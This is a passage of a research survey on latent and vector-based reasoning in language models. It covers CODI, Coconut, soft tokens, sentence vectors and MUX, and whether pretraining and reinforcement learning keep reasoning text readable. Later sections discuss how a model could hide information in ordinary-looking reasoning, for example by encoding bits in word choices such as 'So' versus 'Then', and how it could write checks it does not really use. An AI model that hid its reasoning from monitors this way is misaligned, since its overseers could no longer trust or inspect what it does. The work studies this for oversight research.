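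Longer chains may also be harder to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite work by Liang and Pan, who trained CODI on a calculation that repeats the same operation. With three or more steps, the results from the middle of the chain no longer appeared in the vectors, and the model did the last step only as it produced the answer.

These vectors might be readable only because the models learned from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe raise this possibility themselves, and Aswal and colleagues have evidence for it. They took a GPT-2 model trained only to write out its steps and made it produce vectors instead. Correct intermediate results appeared in those vectors too, although less often than in CODI's. They hardly ever appeared in the original GPT-2's vectors, but that model could hardly solve the problems in any form, so there were few correct results to find.

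This makes sense, because the network uses its top vector to predict the next word. A model that has learned to write 30 after "10 × 3 =" already produces a top vector that points toward the token 30, and latent training starts from there. A model that learned to use vectors without any written solutions would be the cleanest test, but none of these four methods produces a good model that way. Without its written stages, Coconut does worse on GSM8K than a model that answers immediately.

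Being able to read intermediate results inside a model also doesn't prove that the model uses them. The pause-token version of GPT-2 had correct intermediate results at its pause tokens more often than CODI had them in its vectors, but it scored 26.4% on arithmetic, compared with 41.8% for CODI. The strongest evidence that a model uses its readable results therefore comes from the CODI model in the 2025 experiment, where changing the value in a vector sometimes changed the answer to match.

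### Larger models

Most of these results come from models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained larger models in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with CODI, which beat Coconut on every test. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, and StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that need several pieces of common knowledge.

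| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.9 | 13.4 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7 | 14.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1 | 17.9 | 80.9 |

Chang and colleagues don't report how the same models scored with written steps or with no reasoning, so we can't tell from the table how much the vectors helped. But the arithmetic scores are low for models of this size. CODI with Llama-3.2-1B got 56.0% in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication, and a model from the same family with about eight times as many parameters scored less than five points higher. In Ramji and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B solved 82.4% of the much harder MATH-500 competition problems when it wrote its steps and had no additional training. It is hard to explain why such a model would miss more than a third of grade-school problems unless it had lost much of its ability through reasoning in vectors or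 the training for it.

Chang and colleagues are more optimistic and describe the vectors as faithful, compressed records of reasoning steps. They used a linear formula to reconstruct the hidden vectors of written steps fairly well from the latent vectors. Small edits that pushed an early vector toward the correct answer changed the model's answer in 21% to 24% of cases.

Their other interventions suggest that the vectors had little influence. Removing all of them changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing a problem's written reasoning with that from another problem changed 95.0% of answers, but replacing its vectors in the same way changed only 2.5%, presumably because the models could work out the original answers from the question. Chang and colleagues emphasise that transplanted vectors shifted the probabilities toward the other problem's answer more often than transplanted text did, in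 48.3% of cases compared with 30.0%. But the vectors' shifts were tiny and almost never changed the answer. An edit aimed at the correct answer shows that a vector can affect the output, but not that the model normally gets its answer from the vector.

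## Do blends of words and sentence-level vectors improve on single words?

A pretrained network has only received the input vectors of tokens, so a raw hidden vector is an unfamiliar input. Some researchers have instead tried inputs closer to words, such as soft tokens, which average several tokens' input vectors, weighted by their probabilities. Other methods train one vector to represent a whole reasoning step, such as a sentence or equation. Soft tokens have brought small gains at best, and much of the gain seems to come from random noise added to the blend. Vectors for whole steps have come close to written reasoning on several tasks and have sometimes beaten it in small models.

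### Feeding in 60% "add" and 40% "multiply"

Suppose a model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 as its next word and "multiply" a probability of 0.4. Instead of picking one of them, the program feeds in

0.6 × E(add) + 0.4 × E(multiply)

where E again stands for a token's input vector. If E(add) were (1, 0) and E(multiply) were (0, 1), the next input would be (0.6, 0.4). Sampling would feed in either (1, 0) or (0, 1) and lose the probabilities.

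In *Soft Thinking*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) proposed using soft tokens in existing models without further training. They argue that hidden vectors suit larger models badly, because models with more than about 7 billion parameters usually have separate sets of vectors for reading and predicting tokens. A soft token is made only from the vectors used for reading.

They also argue that a blend lets the model follow several paths at once. If the model would reach the right answer 90% of the time after "add" and 10% of the time after "multiply", then over many samples it would be right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that a single pass with the blended vector gives about the same probabilities as averaging over both paths. This would be true if the network's output changed in proportion to its input, but a network with many layers doesn't necessarily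 work that way.

In their tests, soft tokens raised the average score of QwQ-32B on four benchmarks from 83.8% to 86.3%, with 11.6% fewer tokens. The method also ends the reasoning once the model has been confident for several steps in a row, because long runs of blends can make a model repeat itself. That rule may account for some of the reduction in tokens.

### The leading word wins

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, used the code from *Soft Thinking* and got the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues had reported that soft tokens raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output from 72.1% to 76.7%. Wu and colleagues found that the same model's score fell from 72.1% to 62.0%. The table gives their averages over eight tests of mathematics, science and programming. Greedy decoding means always picking the most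 probable token.

| Model | Greedy | Sampling | Soft tokens | Soft tokens with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6 | 78.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

Plain soft tokens did worse than sampling with every model. To find out why, Wu and colleagues ran the network at the same point with three different inputs: the blend, its most probable word alone, and its second most probable word alone. The blend led to nearly the same predictions as the most probable word, and usually to very different predictions from the second.

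That could be because the blends consisted almost entirely of one word. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found that QwQ-32B's soft tokens were, on average, about as mixed as a blend of 96% one word and 4% another. The more evenly mixed tokens often combined prepositions or punctuation marks. Replacing a soft token with its leading word barely changed the hidden vectors (their cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means the same direction), but we should expect that when the blend contains so little of any second word.

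In a better test, Wu and colleagues picked points where the top two words led to different continuations and set their weights in the blend to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand. The logit lens showed signs of both continuations in the first two or three layers. After that, the first word's continuation dominated as the second's faded.

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, asked a model the colour of a thing represented by a blend of word vectors, such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky". A model that preserved these proportions would answer red half the time. Across six such sets of words and ten wordings of the question, the model gave its most likely colour an average probability of 99.5%.

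Backour also compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same design, using a score that is 1 if the proportions of a two-word blend survive to the last layer and 0 if the network switches abruptly from one word to the other at an even mix. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.63 trained and 0.82 untrained, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.13 trained and 0.61 untrained. Training made the collapse worse in both models, and the larger model preserved blends less well. This makes sense, since every input in pretraining was exactly one token.

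A second cause would remain even if the network preserved blends perfectly. Let w be the weight on the first word and u = 2w − 1, so that u is 0 for an even blend and 1 for the first word alone. If neither word has an advantage overall, Backour shows that one step changes u to

tanh(L × u / 2)

where L measures how differently the two words affect what comes next. Start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so that u is 0.2. If L is 4, the first word's weight grows to 0.69, 0.82, 0.93 and 0.97 in four steps. If L is 1, it shrinks to 0.55, 0.52 and 0.51, and a blend that started at 0.4 and 0.6 ends up in nearly the same place. Either way, the proportions are soon lost. In the two models Backour measured, L was mostly above 2, the point at which the leading word starts to take over.

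Here the leading word gains weight because it was already ahead, whereas a good search would change the weights based on evidence about which path works.

### What the noise does

If a model follows the leading word in each blend, using soft tokens amounts to greedy decoding. The model never takes the path that begins with "multiply", which ordinary sampling would take 40% of the time.

Wu and colleagues restore the element of chance by adding Gumbel noise, a type of random number, to the logarithm of each word's probability. With a separate draw for each word, the chance that a word has the highest total equals its original probability. The probabilities of 0.6 for "add" and 0.4 for "multiply" have logarithms of −0.51 and −0.92. If the draws are 0.1 for "add" and 1.2 for "multiply", the totals are −0.41 and 0.28. At the temperature setting that Wu and colleagues chose, these totals become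 weights of 0.20 and 0.80, so the less probable word gets more weight this time.

The noise therefore restores the random choice that sampling already makes, while the blend keeps some weight on the other word. That remaining weight adds 0.4 to 1.1 points, the difference between the table's last column and its sampling column. The true gain may be a little higher. For QwQ-32B and Skywork-OR1-32B, the eight scores listed with Gumbel noise average 83.6 and 84.6, more than the published averages, so at least one number must be wrong. But the gain may also be inflated, because Wu and colleagues tried seven temperatures for the noisy blends and only one for sampling. A gain of about a point is weak evidence that models use the second word.

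### Reinforcement learning with soft tokens

Perhaps models have to learn to use blends. Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts at the same problem, but a chain of plain soft tokens involves no chance and comes out the same every time. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, solve this by adding random noise to each blended vector. If h is the blend and h′ is the noisy version that the network receives, the log-probability of that step is

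−‖h′ − h‖² / (2σ²) + constant

where σ is the size of the noise, about a third of the typical size of a token's vector. Suppose the blend is (0.6, 0.4) and noise turns it into (0.5, 0.6). If that attempt does better than the other 31 attempts at the same problem, training makes the step more probable, which means moving the model's own blend toward (0.5, 0.6). The method needs no written solutions and can train chains of hundreds of soft tokens, compared with six vectors in most of the Coconut experiments.

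They also trained models with "fuzzy" tokens, which have the same noise but almost no blending, because nearly all the weight is on the most probable word. The table shows MATH-500 results for models trained on the MATH problems. All the models wrote ordinary tokens during the test. The first figure for each model is its accuracy in one greedy attempt, and the second is the percentage of problems it solved at least once in 32 sampled attempts.

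| Tokens in training | Llama-3.2-3B, one attempt | 32 attempts | Qwen2.5-3B, one attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.0 | 82.0 | 29.0 | 81.0 |
| Ordinary | 49.1 | 78.7 | 59.0 | 83.6 |
| Fuzzy | 48.5 | 81.5 | 58.1 | 84.4 |
| Soft | 44.5 | 82.2 | 54.7 | 84.4 |

Butt and colleagues describe the methods as broadly comparable when a model gets one attempt. This holds for fuzzy tokens, but soft tokens scored more than four points below ordinary ones here. With 32 attempts, soft and fuzzy training did better than ordinary training. For Llama, though, soft training only kept the score at its level before training, while ordinary training lowered it. The noise seems to preserve variety in a model's attempts. All the models sampled at the same temperature, so a higher one might have restored some variety to the ordinarily trained model.

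Ordinary training on GSM8K also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 from 44.4% to 20.2%, but the model scored 44.7% after soft training and 44.6% after fuzzy training. Fuzzy tokens did as well as soft ones here and in most of the other comparisons, so the benefit probably comes from the noise and not from the blend.

The results at test time support this. The Llama-3.2-3B model trained on GSM8K with soft tokens scored 77.2% on that test when it wrote ordinary tokens and 74.5% when it used soft ones. With 32 attempts, the figures were 97.9% and 94.2%. Ordinary tokens generally worked best for every model, regardless of how it was trained. If blends held intermediate results that single words could not, removing them should have lowered the scores. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) likewise uses blends mainly to widen exploration during training, and ordinary tokens afterwards.

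Other groups report more positive results. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses Gumbel noise in reinforcement learning and claims to outperform training with ordinary tokens. In *Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the model samples several tokens at each step and combines their vectors into one input. In the example, three draws might give "add", "multiply" and "add". When the model is 99% sure of a word, all three draws give that word about 97% of the time, and the input is then just that word. *Multiplex Thinking* reports higher accuracy on hard mathematics than reinforcement learning with ordinary tokens, with anywhere from one to 1,024 attempts, and its reasoning is shorter. This is the best result for blends so far. Random draws may again explain part of the improvement, but ordinary sampling also uses random draws, so combining the vectors probably helps too.

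### One vector for each sentence

A soft token still represents one position in the text. In *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-2 predict a vector for the whole next sentence, which a separate decoder can turn into words. These are the models that tolerated noise better when they converted each vector into words and back.

They compared two kinds of vector. A semantic vector encodes a sentence, and the decoder is trained to reproduce that sentence from it. A contextual vector encodes the question and the steps so far, and the decoder is trained to produce the next step from it. One version of the contextual vectors is also trained to be close to the semantic vectors of the same sentences. The table shows accuracy when the model passed its vectors on directly, without turning them into text. CommonsenseQA asks questions about everyday knowledge,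 and Blocksworld asks for a plan to rearrange stacked blocks.

| Method | ProsQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 76.7 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 36.8 |
| Written steps | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
| Semantic vectors | 86.0 | 27.5 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| Contextual vectors | 92.6 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 70.5 |
| Contextual, pulled toward semantic | 81.6 | 35.5 | 38.3 | 80.8 |

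The ProsQA lead means little, because written steps hardly helped there. Blocksworld is a better test, because written steps more than doubled the score. The best sentence vectors came within four points of the written-step score, while Coconut scored only 37.9%. The semantic vectors failed on Blocksworld even though the decoder could reproduce every sentence from them exactly, so a vector can hold the full wording of a step and still be of little use for working out the next one.

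The version in the last row used 30% to 62% less computation than written steps, depending on the task. However, the researchers gave the model a perfect signal of when to stop reasoning, and a real system would have to learn when to stop. Turning each vector into a sentence and back before the next step made no consistent difference to accuracy. For the vectors in the last row, it raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 35.5% to 40.3% but lowered it on Blocksworld from 80.8% to 76.3%.

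### One vector for each equation

MUX trains each vector to represent a short span of a written solution, usually one equation. From each vector, the model's output layer has to produce a list of the tokens in that span, weighted by position as described earlier. MUX uses this list only in training. When solving a problem, the model feeds back six plain hidden vectors, as CODI does. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved by models trained on solutions written as equations or as sentences.

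| Model and solutions | No reasoning | CODI | MUX | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, equations | 19.1 | 43.7 | 48.1 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, equations | 30.9 | 55.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, equations | 38.3 | 60.8 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, equations | 39.5 | 61.1 | 68.1 | 71.7 |
| GPT-2, sentences | 19.1 | 34.1 | 37.4 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, sentences | 30.9 | 47.9 | 50.3 | 53.2 |

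MUX beat written steps with GPT-2 but not with the larger models. It did better on some other collections of word problems, such as SVAMP, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.1% with MUX and 73.1% with written steps. With solutions in sentences, a variant that computes 24 vectors together and revises them in three rounds scored 57.2% on Llama-3.2-1B, four points more than writing the sentences out. The scores for written equations come from other groups' papers, so small differences from them mean little.

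MUX also did well at search. In one task, the model gets a list of numbers and has to give each a plus or minus sign so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 3 and 4, the best total is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1. After two numbers, the running total could be 5, 1, −1 or −5, and one vector can hold all four. MUX solved 99.6% of these problems, Coconut 92.8% and a model that wrote out its steps 84.6%. The theory predicts that blends have an advantage on this kind of problem, and here the trained model achieved it.

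All of these methods still depend on the vocabulary. Soft tokens are averages of token vectors, Hwang and colleagues train their vectors through a decoder that writes sentences, and MUX's targets are lists of tokens. Where these methods do better than single words, their results are evidence against committing to one word at a time, but not against using words as the units of a model's state. The word-based targets contributed substantially to MUX's results. When trained without imitating a written-reasoning model, Llama-3.2-1B scored 32.7% with no targets for its six vectors and 48.2% with targets for all six.

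The order of the tokens within each span mattered much less. Equal weights, which lose that order, scored 54.2%, compared with 57.2% for the best weights. In an equation such as 60/2 = 30, a model can usually guess the order from the numbers.

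## Does pretraining on language push models toward readable state?

Most alternatives to written words have worked best when a network already trained on human text learned them from written solutions. Levy and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining on natural language also gives models an inductive bias to reason "in accordance with its semantics", that is, to use written words in their ordinary senses. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. If the hypothesis is right, a model that could solve a problem equally well with the plain Catalan list or the list shifted by 10 would tend to learn the plain one.

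Levy and colleagues suggest that pretraining may push models toward readable state because elaborate codes may conflict with the training distribution, meaning the patterns of text that the model learned to predict. Such codes may also take additional computation, which pretraining would discourage.

### Why a private code might be hard to learn

Human text nearly always continues "63 + 3 =" with 66. Suppose a pretrained model gives 66 a probability of 0.99 and gives 76, the same result shifted by 10, a probability of 0.0001. The pretraining loss, −log p, is then 0.01 for 66 and 9.2 for 76. To write results shifted by 10, the model would have to overcome a tendency it learned from a huge number of ordinary sums.

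The argument about computation is less general. Decoding the shifted Catalan list takes extra steps, and a network with a fixed number of layers may have few to spare. But this assumes that the network computes in ordinary numbers and then disguises them. A network trained from scratch could learn that a written 24 stands for 14 without extra computation, because it has to learn a meaning for every token anyway. A pretrained network needs the extra steps because 24 must keep its usual meaning in the question and the answer, so it has to work out which meaning applies. Some codes would also save computation, as abbreviations save people effort. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the best state for a computation might be opaque to human readers.

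Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they conjecture that the codes in real models are likely far more intricate than adding 10, because other research has found that models can embed useful information in text in ways people don't see.

The hypothesis leads to several predictions:

- Models should reason more accurately in forms that are common in their pretraining data.
- Reinforcement learning should mostly strengthen ways of reasoning that the pretrained model already has.
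- Models should learn more from examples that resemble what they would write themselves.
- Changing a written result should change the later steps as its ordinary meaning predicts.

Except for the prediction about changing a written result, all of these would also hold if models simply did better with familiar text.

The comparisons between human languages mostly fit the prediction about common forms, with exceptions such as Qwen2.5-Math's poor reasoning in Chinese. Guo and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found that models able to translate a rare encoding of English may still reason worse in it, and that models do better with encodings that appear more often in pretraining data.

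### What reinforcement learning gets to reward

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the pretrained model assigns each step a probability of 0.3 given the previous steps. The whole sequence then has a probability of 0.3¹⁰, so it appears about six times in a million attempts. If the steps are in an unfamiliar code and each has a probability of 0.001, the sequence appears about once in 10³⁰ attempts. That is too rare for reinforcement learning ever to reward the code, however well it works.

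The six-in-a-million probability is for one exact sequence, but an ordinary solution can be worded in many ways. If 50,000 wordings, each with that probability, all led to the right answer, about 30% of attempts would succeed.

Dobler and colleagues ran into this limit because they could reward a reasoning language only if the model already used it occasionally. The same limit may explain why reinforcement learning alone did not help Ramji and colleagues' model reason in 64 new symbols.

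However, the calculation assumes that a code is useful only once it is complete. Suppose the model writes a certain odd abbreviation with a probability of 0.001, and that this abbreviation by itself makes a right answer more likely. It would appear about 1,000 times in a million attempts, and training could make it common before the next abbreviation appeared. Ten such changes in a row could produce a code that the original model would never have written in a single attempt. Experiments are needed to determine whether reasoning text drifts like this during training.

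The shifted numbers would be harder to learn gradually. A model that started writing 24 for 14 but still read it as 24 would get wrong answers, so training would discourage the change before the model learned to read the code. The exploration argument is therefore strong against codes that require the model to change how it writes and reads at the same time, but weak against codes that can develop through small, useful changes. It also doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, where developers supply the text and the model doesn't have to discover it.

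### Steering a base model into reasoning

If reinforcement learning mostly selects from what a model can already do, much of its benefit should be available without changing the model's weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, using nine pairs of models, each made up of a pretrained base model and a reasoning model developed from it. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, four were trained on reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1 (distillation), and the ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

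The researchers sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's text into 5 to 15 kinds, based on each sentence's average hidden vector. One kind might be sentences that check a result, and another might be sentences that set a subgoal. For each kind, they then trained a vector to add to the base model's hidden vectors. Adding it made the base model more likely to continue as the reasoning model would.

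Finally, they had the base model solve problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. When the two models agreed on the next token, the program wrote it. When they disagreed, the program used the reasoning model's hidden vectors to identify what kind of step should come next, added the matching vector to the base model, and let the base model choose the token.

The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved. The last column gives the share of the gap between the base and reasoning models that this hybrid closed. For ORZ-32B, that share is (81.8 − 61.1) / (95.8 − 61.1), or 60%.

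| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
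| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for the models trained with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for distilled models, but that figure matches the published scores only if QwQ-32B is counted as distilled. The four models trained only by distillation average about 8.5%.

For the models trained with reinforcement learning, the program added a vector at only about 5% to 12% of tokens. The choice of vector mattered. In tests on two of these pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap, while adding the vector for a randomly chosen kind of step closed only 20% to 28%. Random vectors of the same size made the base model worse.

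Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones. This fits the exploration argument, because reinforcement learning, unlike distillation, starts from the model's own attempts.

The hybrid gets a lot of help from the reasoning model, though, which is present throughout. Disagreement between the two models may signal that the base model is about to make a mistake. Adding vectors at random positions closed 28% of the gap for the larger model and made the smaller one worse, so knowing when to intervene mattered a good deal. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may have failed to capture what distilled models learned, in which case their results would overstate the contrast between the two kinds of training. The evidence is also limited to mathematics.

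Even so, the results suggest that habits such as checking a result or returning to an earlier step come largely from pretraining. That would help explain why the reasoning text of models rewarded only for correct answers still resembles human working. But a model can write a sentence that looks like a check without using it as one, and the experiment doesn't test whether this happens.

### Flawed solutions in a familiar style

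Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether models learn better from text that resembles their own in *Shape of Thought* (2025). They fine-tuned small models on three kinds of solutions to the same sort of problems: correct solutions written by people, solutions from a larger model (Gemma-2-27B-IT) with right final answers, and solutions from that larger model with wrong final answers. In some experiments, they also had the larger model reword the human solutions without changing their content. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after each kind of training. MBPP is a set of Python programming problems.

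| Model and problems | Human solutions | Human, reworded | Larger model, wrong answers | Larger model, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH-500 | 17 | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH-500 | 30 | 37 | 32 | 34 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29 | – | 40 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39 | – | 59 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40 | 45 | 43 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | 28 | 46 | 45 | 47 |

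In every row, the models learned more from solutions with wrong answers than from correct human solutions. Chandra and colleagues attribute this partly to how predictable the text was. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma-2-2B's loss per token was 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.57 on the larger model's solutions, which correspond to average token probabilities of about 42% and 57%.

Their other explanation is that many of the "wrong" solutions were mostly right. Six of the ten wrong-answer solutions they examined from Gemma-2-27B-IT had only minor problems. Four of ten right-answer solutions were fundamentally flawed. In one of these, a student has to choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. The solution correctly finds three programs that include both mathematics courses. For programs with only algebra, and again for those with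 only geometry, the solution has the student choose one more course from history, art and Latin, which gives three options. The student actually needs two more, but there are also three ways to choose two courses from three, so the total of nine is right.

To separate style from content, Chandra and colleagues had the same larger model write solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with its right-answer solutions and trained Gemma-2-2B on the result:

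| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | MATH-500, % correct | Loss at start of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 18 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 14 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 12 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 8 | 0.59 |

The flawed solutions were about as predictable as the good ones, but fine-tuning on them gave 8% accuracy, compared with 23% for the good solutions and 12% without fine-tuning. Familiar text therefore didn't help when its content was bad. On Countdown, where the task is to reach a target number by combining given numbers, training on solutions with wrong answers also helped much less than training on those with right answers (16% compared with 36% for Gemma-2-2B).

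The paper's results support the claim that a model can learn more from mostly correct solutions in a familiar style than from fully correct ones in an unfamiliar style. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's subtitle, that distribution matters more than correctness in reasoning tasks.

The rewording experiment supports the idea that style matters, but it's unclear how much of the gain came from familiarity. In a separate measurement, the average probability per token of the human solutions rose from 25.0% before rewording to 25.8% after, a small change to explain gains of 3 and 7 points on MATH-500. The larger model may also have made the steps clearer or more explicit, despite instructions to add nothing. All the scores are the best each model reached during training, so they are probably somewhat too high.

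### Words inside the network

If a network's hidden vectors already represent intermediate results as words, writing those words would take little translation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, presents evidence that some hidden vectors do.

The researchers looked for vectors that make a model more likely to write a particular word, either immediately or later. At each layer, they measured how a small change in the hidden vector affects the top-layer vectors at that position and later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix J for the layer. If W is the matrix that turns top vectors into scores for words, the scores for a hidden vector h are, apart from a rescaling step,

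W × J × h

The logit lens is the special case where J leaves h unchanged. Averaging over many prompts picks out words the model is generally ready to use, even if it doesn't write them this time.

For one prompt, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 without writing "spider", but the word appeared in the scores at its middle layers. When the researchers replaced the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, this kind of swap made the answer that matched the new word the model's top choice 70% of the time.

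These word-linked vectors never account for more than 10% of the variance in the network's hidden vectors. In another test, the researchers estimated the vector for an unspoken concept by a different method, then split it into a word-linked part and a remainder. The word-linked part accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers kept the word-linked part from changing in response.

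Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that these representations exist after pretraining, before the model learns to act as an assistant. It also reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open model. The researchers suspect that the representations are almost all words because writing words is the only thing the model can do.

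This makes the argument about computation more plausible. If later layers already use the vector for "spider" to find the number of legs, a model that writes "spider" and reads it back can use the word in the same way. A private code would require an extra translation step. But the experiment covers steps inside the network that the model doesn't write out, so it doesn't show how the model uses a word it has written and read back.

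The method also searches only for vectors linked to single tokens, so it would miss a concept with no one-word name. The vectors for number words were the least active before any intervention, and swapping them rarely worked. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, which matters because so much of the evidence about written reasoning comes from arithmetic. The words linked to the vectors can also be in a different language from the text. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", replacing the English vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to the word for "long".

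In one experiment that did involve written steps, the researchers removed the ten most active word-linked vectors at each position over a range of layers. This harmed accuracy on GSM8K much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They infer that writing lets the model store in text what it would otherwise have to hold internally. That is probably right, but the comparison is biased towards writing. They never removed a vector for a word among the ten most likely next tokens, which protected a result the model was about to write but usually didn't protect the same result when the model answered directly.

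### Familiar words with private uses

A model can be biased toward familiar text without being biased toward text whose meaning matches its use. Suppose that at ten points in a solution, a model could begin a sentence with either "So" or "Then", each with a probability of 0.3. Each of the 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible combinations would appear about six times in a million attempts, as often as the familiar sequence in the earlier example, so reinforcement learning could sample them all. If the model learned to store results in these choices, it could store up to 10 bits in text that looked ordinary.

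Neither the training distribution nor the exploration argument rules this out. The model would still need to learn to read the choices back, but reading them might take little computation. Levy and colleagues similarly argue that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could in principle work as a code for something else.

Besides making certain text familiar, pretraining trains the network to use what it reads. To predict the 66 in "the boxes bring in $63 and the loose rolls $3, so she takes $66", a network has to treat the 63 as 63. It processes its own writing with the same weights, so it should treat a 63 it wrote the same way unless later training changes that. This seems a better argument for the hypothesis than the unfamiliarity of codes or the burden of using them, because it concerns how models use words as well as which words they write. It also fits the finding that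 other models learned almost as well from reworded versions of Claude's scratchpads as from the originals. But a model could use 63 in its ordinary sense and still encode other information in its choice between "So" and "Then".

Levy and colleagues also write that, if their hypothesis is correct, models are biased toward representing state in a way that reflects their internal computation. That claim goes further than the hypothesis supports, because words can have their ordinary meanings without revealing how the model arrived at them, as in the plain Catalan list.

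A direct test would need problems that models can solve by writing results in either plain or shifted form. Researchers could pretrain identical networks on artificial text, with mostly plain results for some networks and mostly shifted results for others, and train them all on these problems with the same reinforcement learning. They could then change a written number and check the later steps to find out which meaning each network used and whether its pretraining determined this.

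## Does reinforcement learning pull reasoning text away from ordinary language?

Reinforcement learning can change the writing habits a model learned in pretraining. It often rewards only the final answer, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning before it is clear or nonsensical. Since 2025, researchers have reported reasoning text that mixes languages, drops words or uses familiar words in strange ways. The strangest examples come from only a few models, and the best-known study relied partly on a badly hosted copy of one of them.

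### What an answer-only reward leaves free

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the expected reward for a question x with correct answer y as

Σ π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every possible reasoning text z, and π is the probability the model assigns. Nothing in this formula favours readable text. Sullivan and Koller prove that a model can drift arbitrarily far from human language without its expected reward ever falling. Supervised training on written solutions limits the drift, because the model has to keep giving those solutions a reasonable probability.

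The method that DeepSeek used for R1 shows how a useless word could spread. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model makes 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt gets the score

(its reward − the average reward) / standard deviation

which applies to the whole attempt. If four of the 16 attempts are right, each right one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Suppose the model writes "marinade" for no reason in two attempts, and both happen to be right. Training then makes "marinade" more likely, although it contributed nothing. Over many questions the word should also turn up in wrong attempts, and the effects should roughly cancel out. But they cancel only on average, so the wording can wander, and the reward does nothing to bring it back.

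Other parts of training also affect the wording. A length penalty favours shorter text and may encourage abbreviations. A penalty for moving away from a reference model favours that model's wording. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Training ran for 10,400 steps, so the penalty could slow the drift, but for most of training it did not measure distance from the original pretrained model.

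Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and they conclude that better models will have to become harder to read. The proof doesn't support this, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. The measure is

Σ P(s) × ln(P(s) / π(s))

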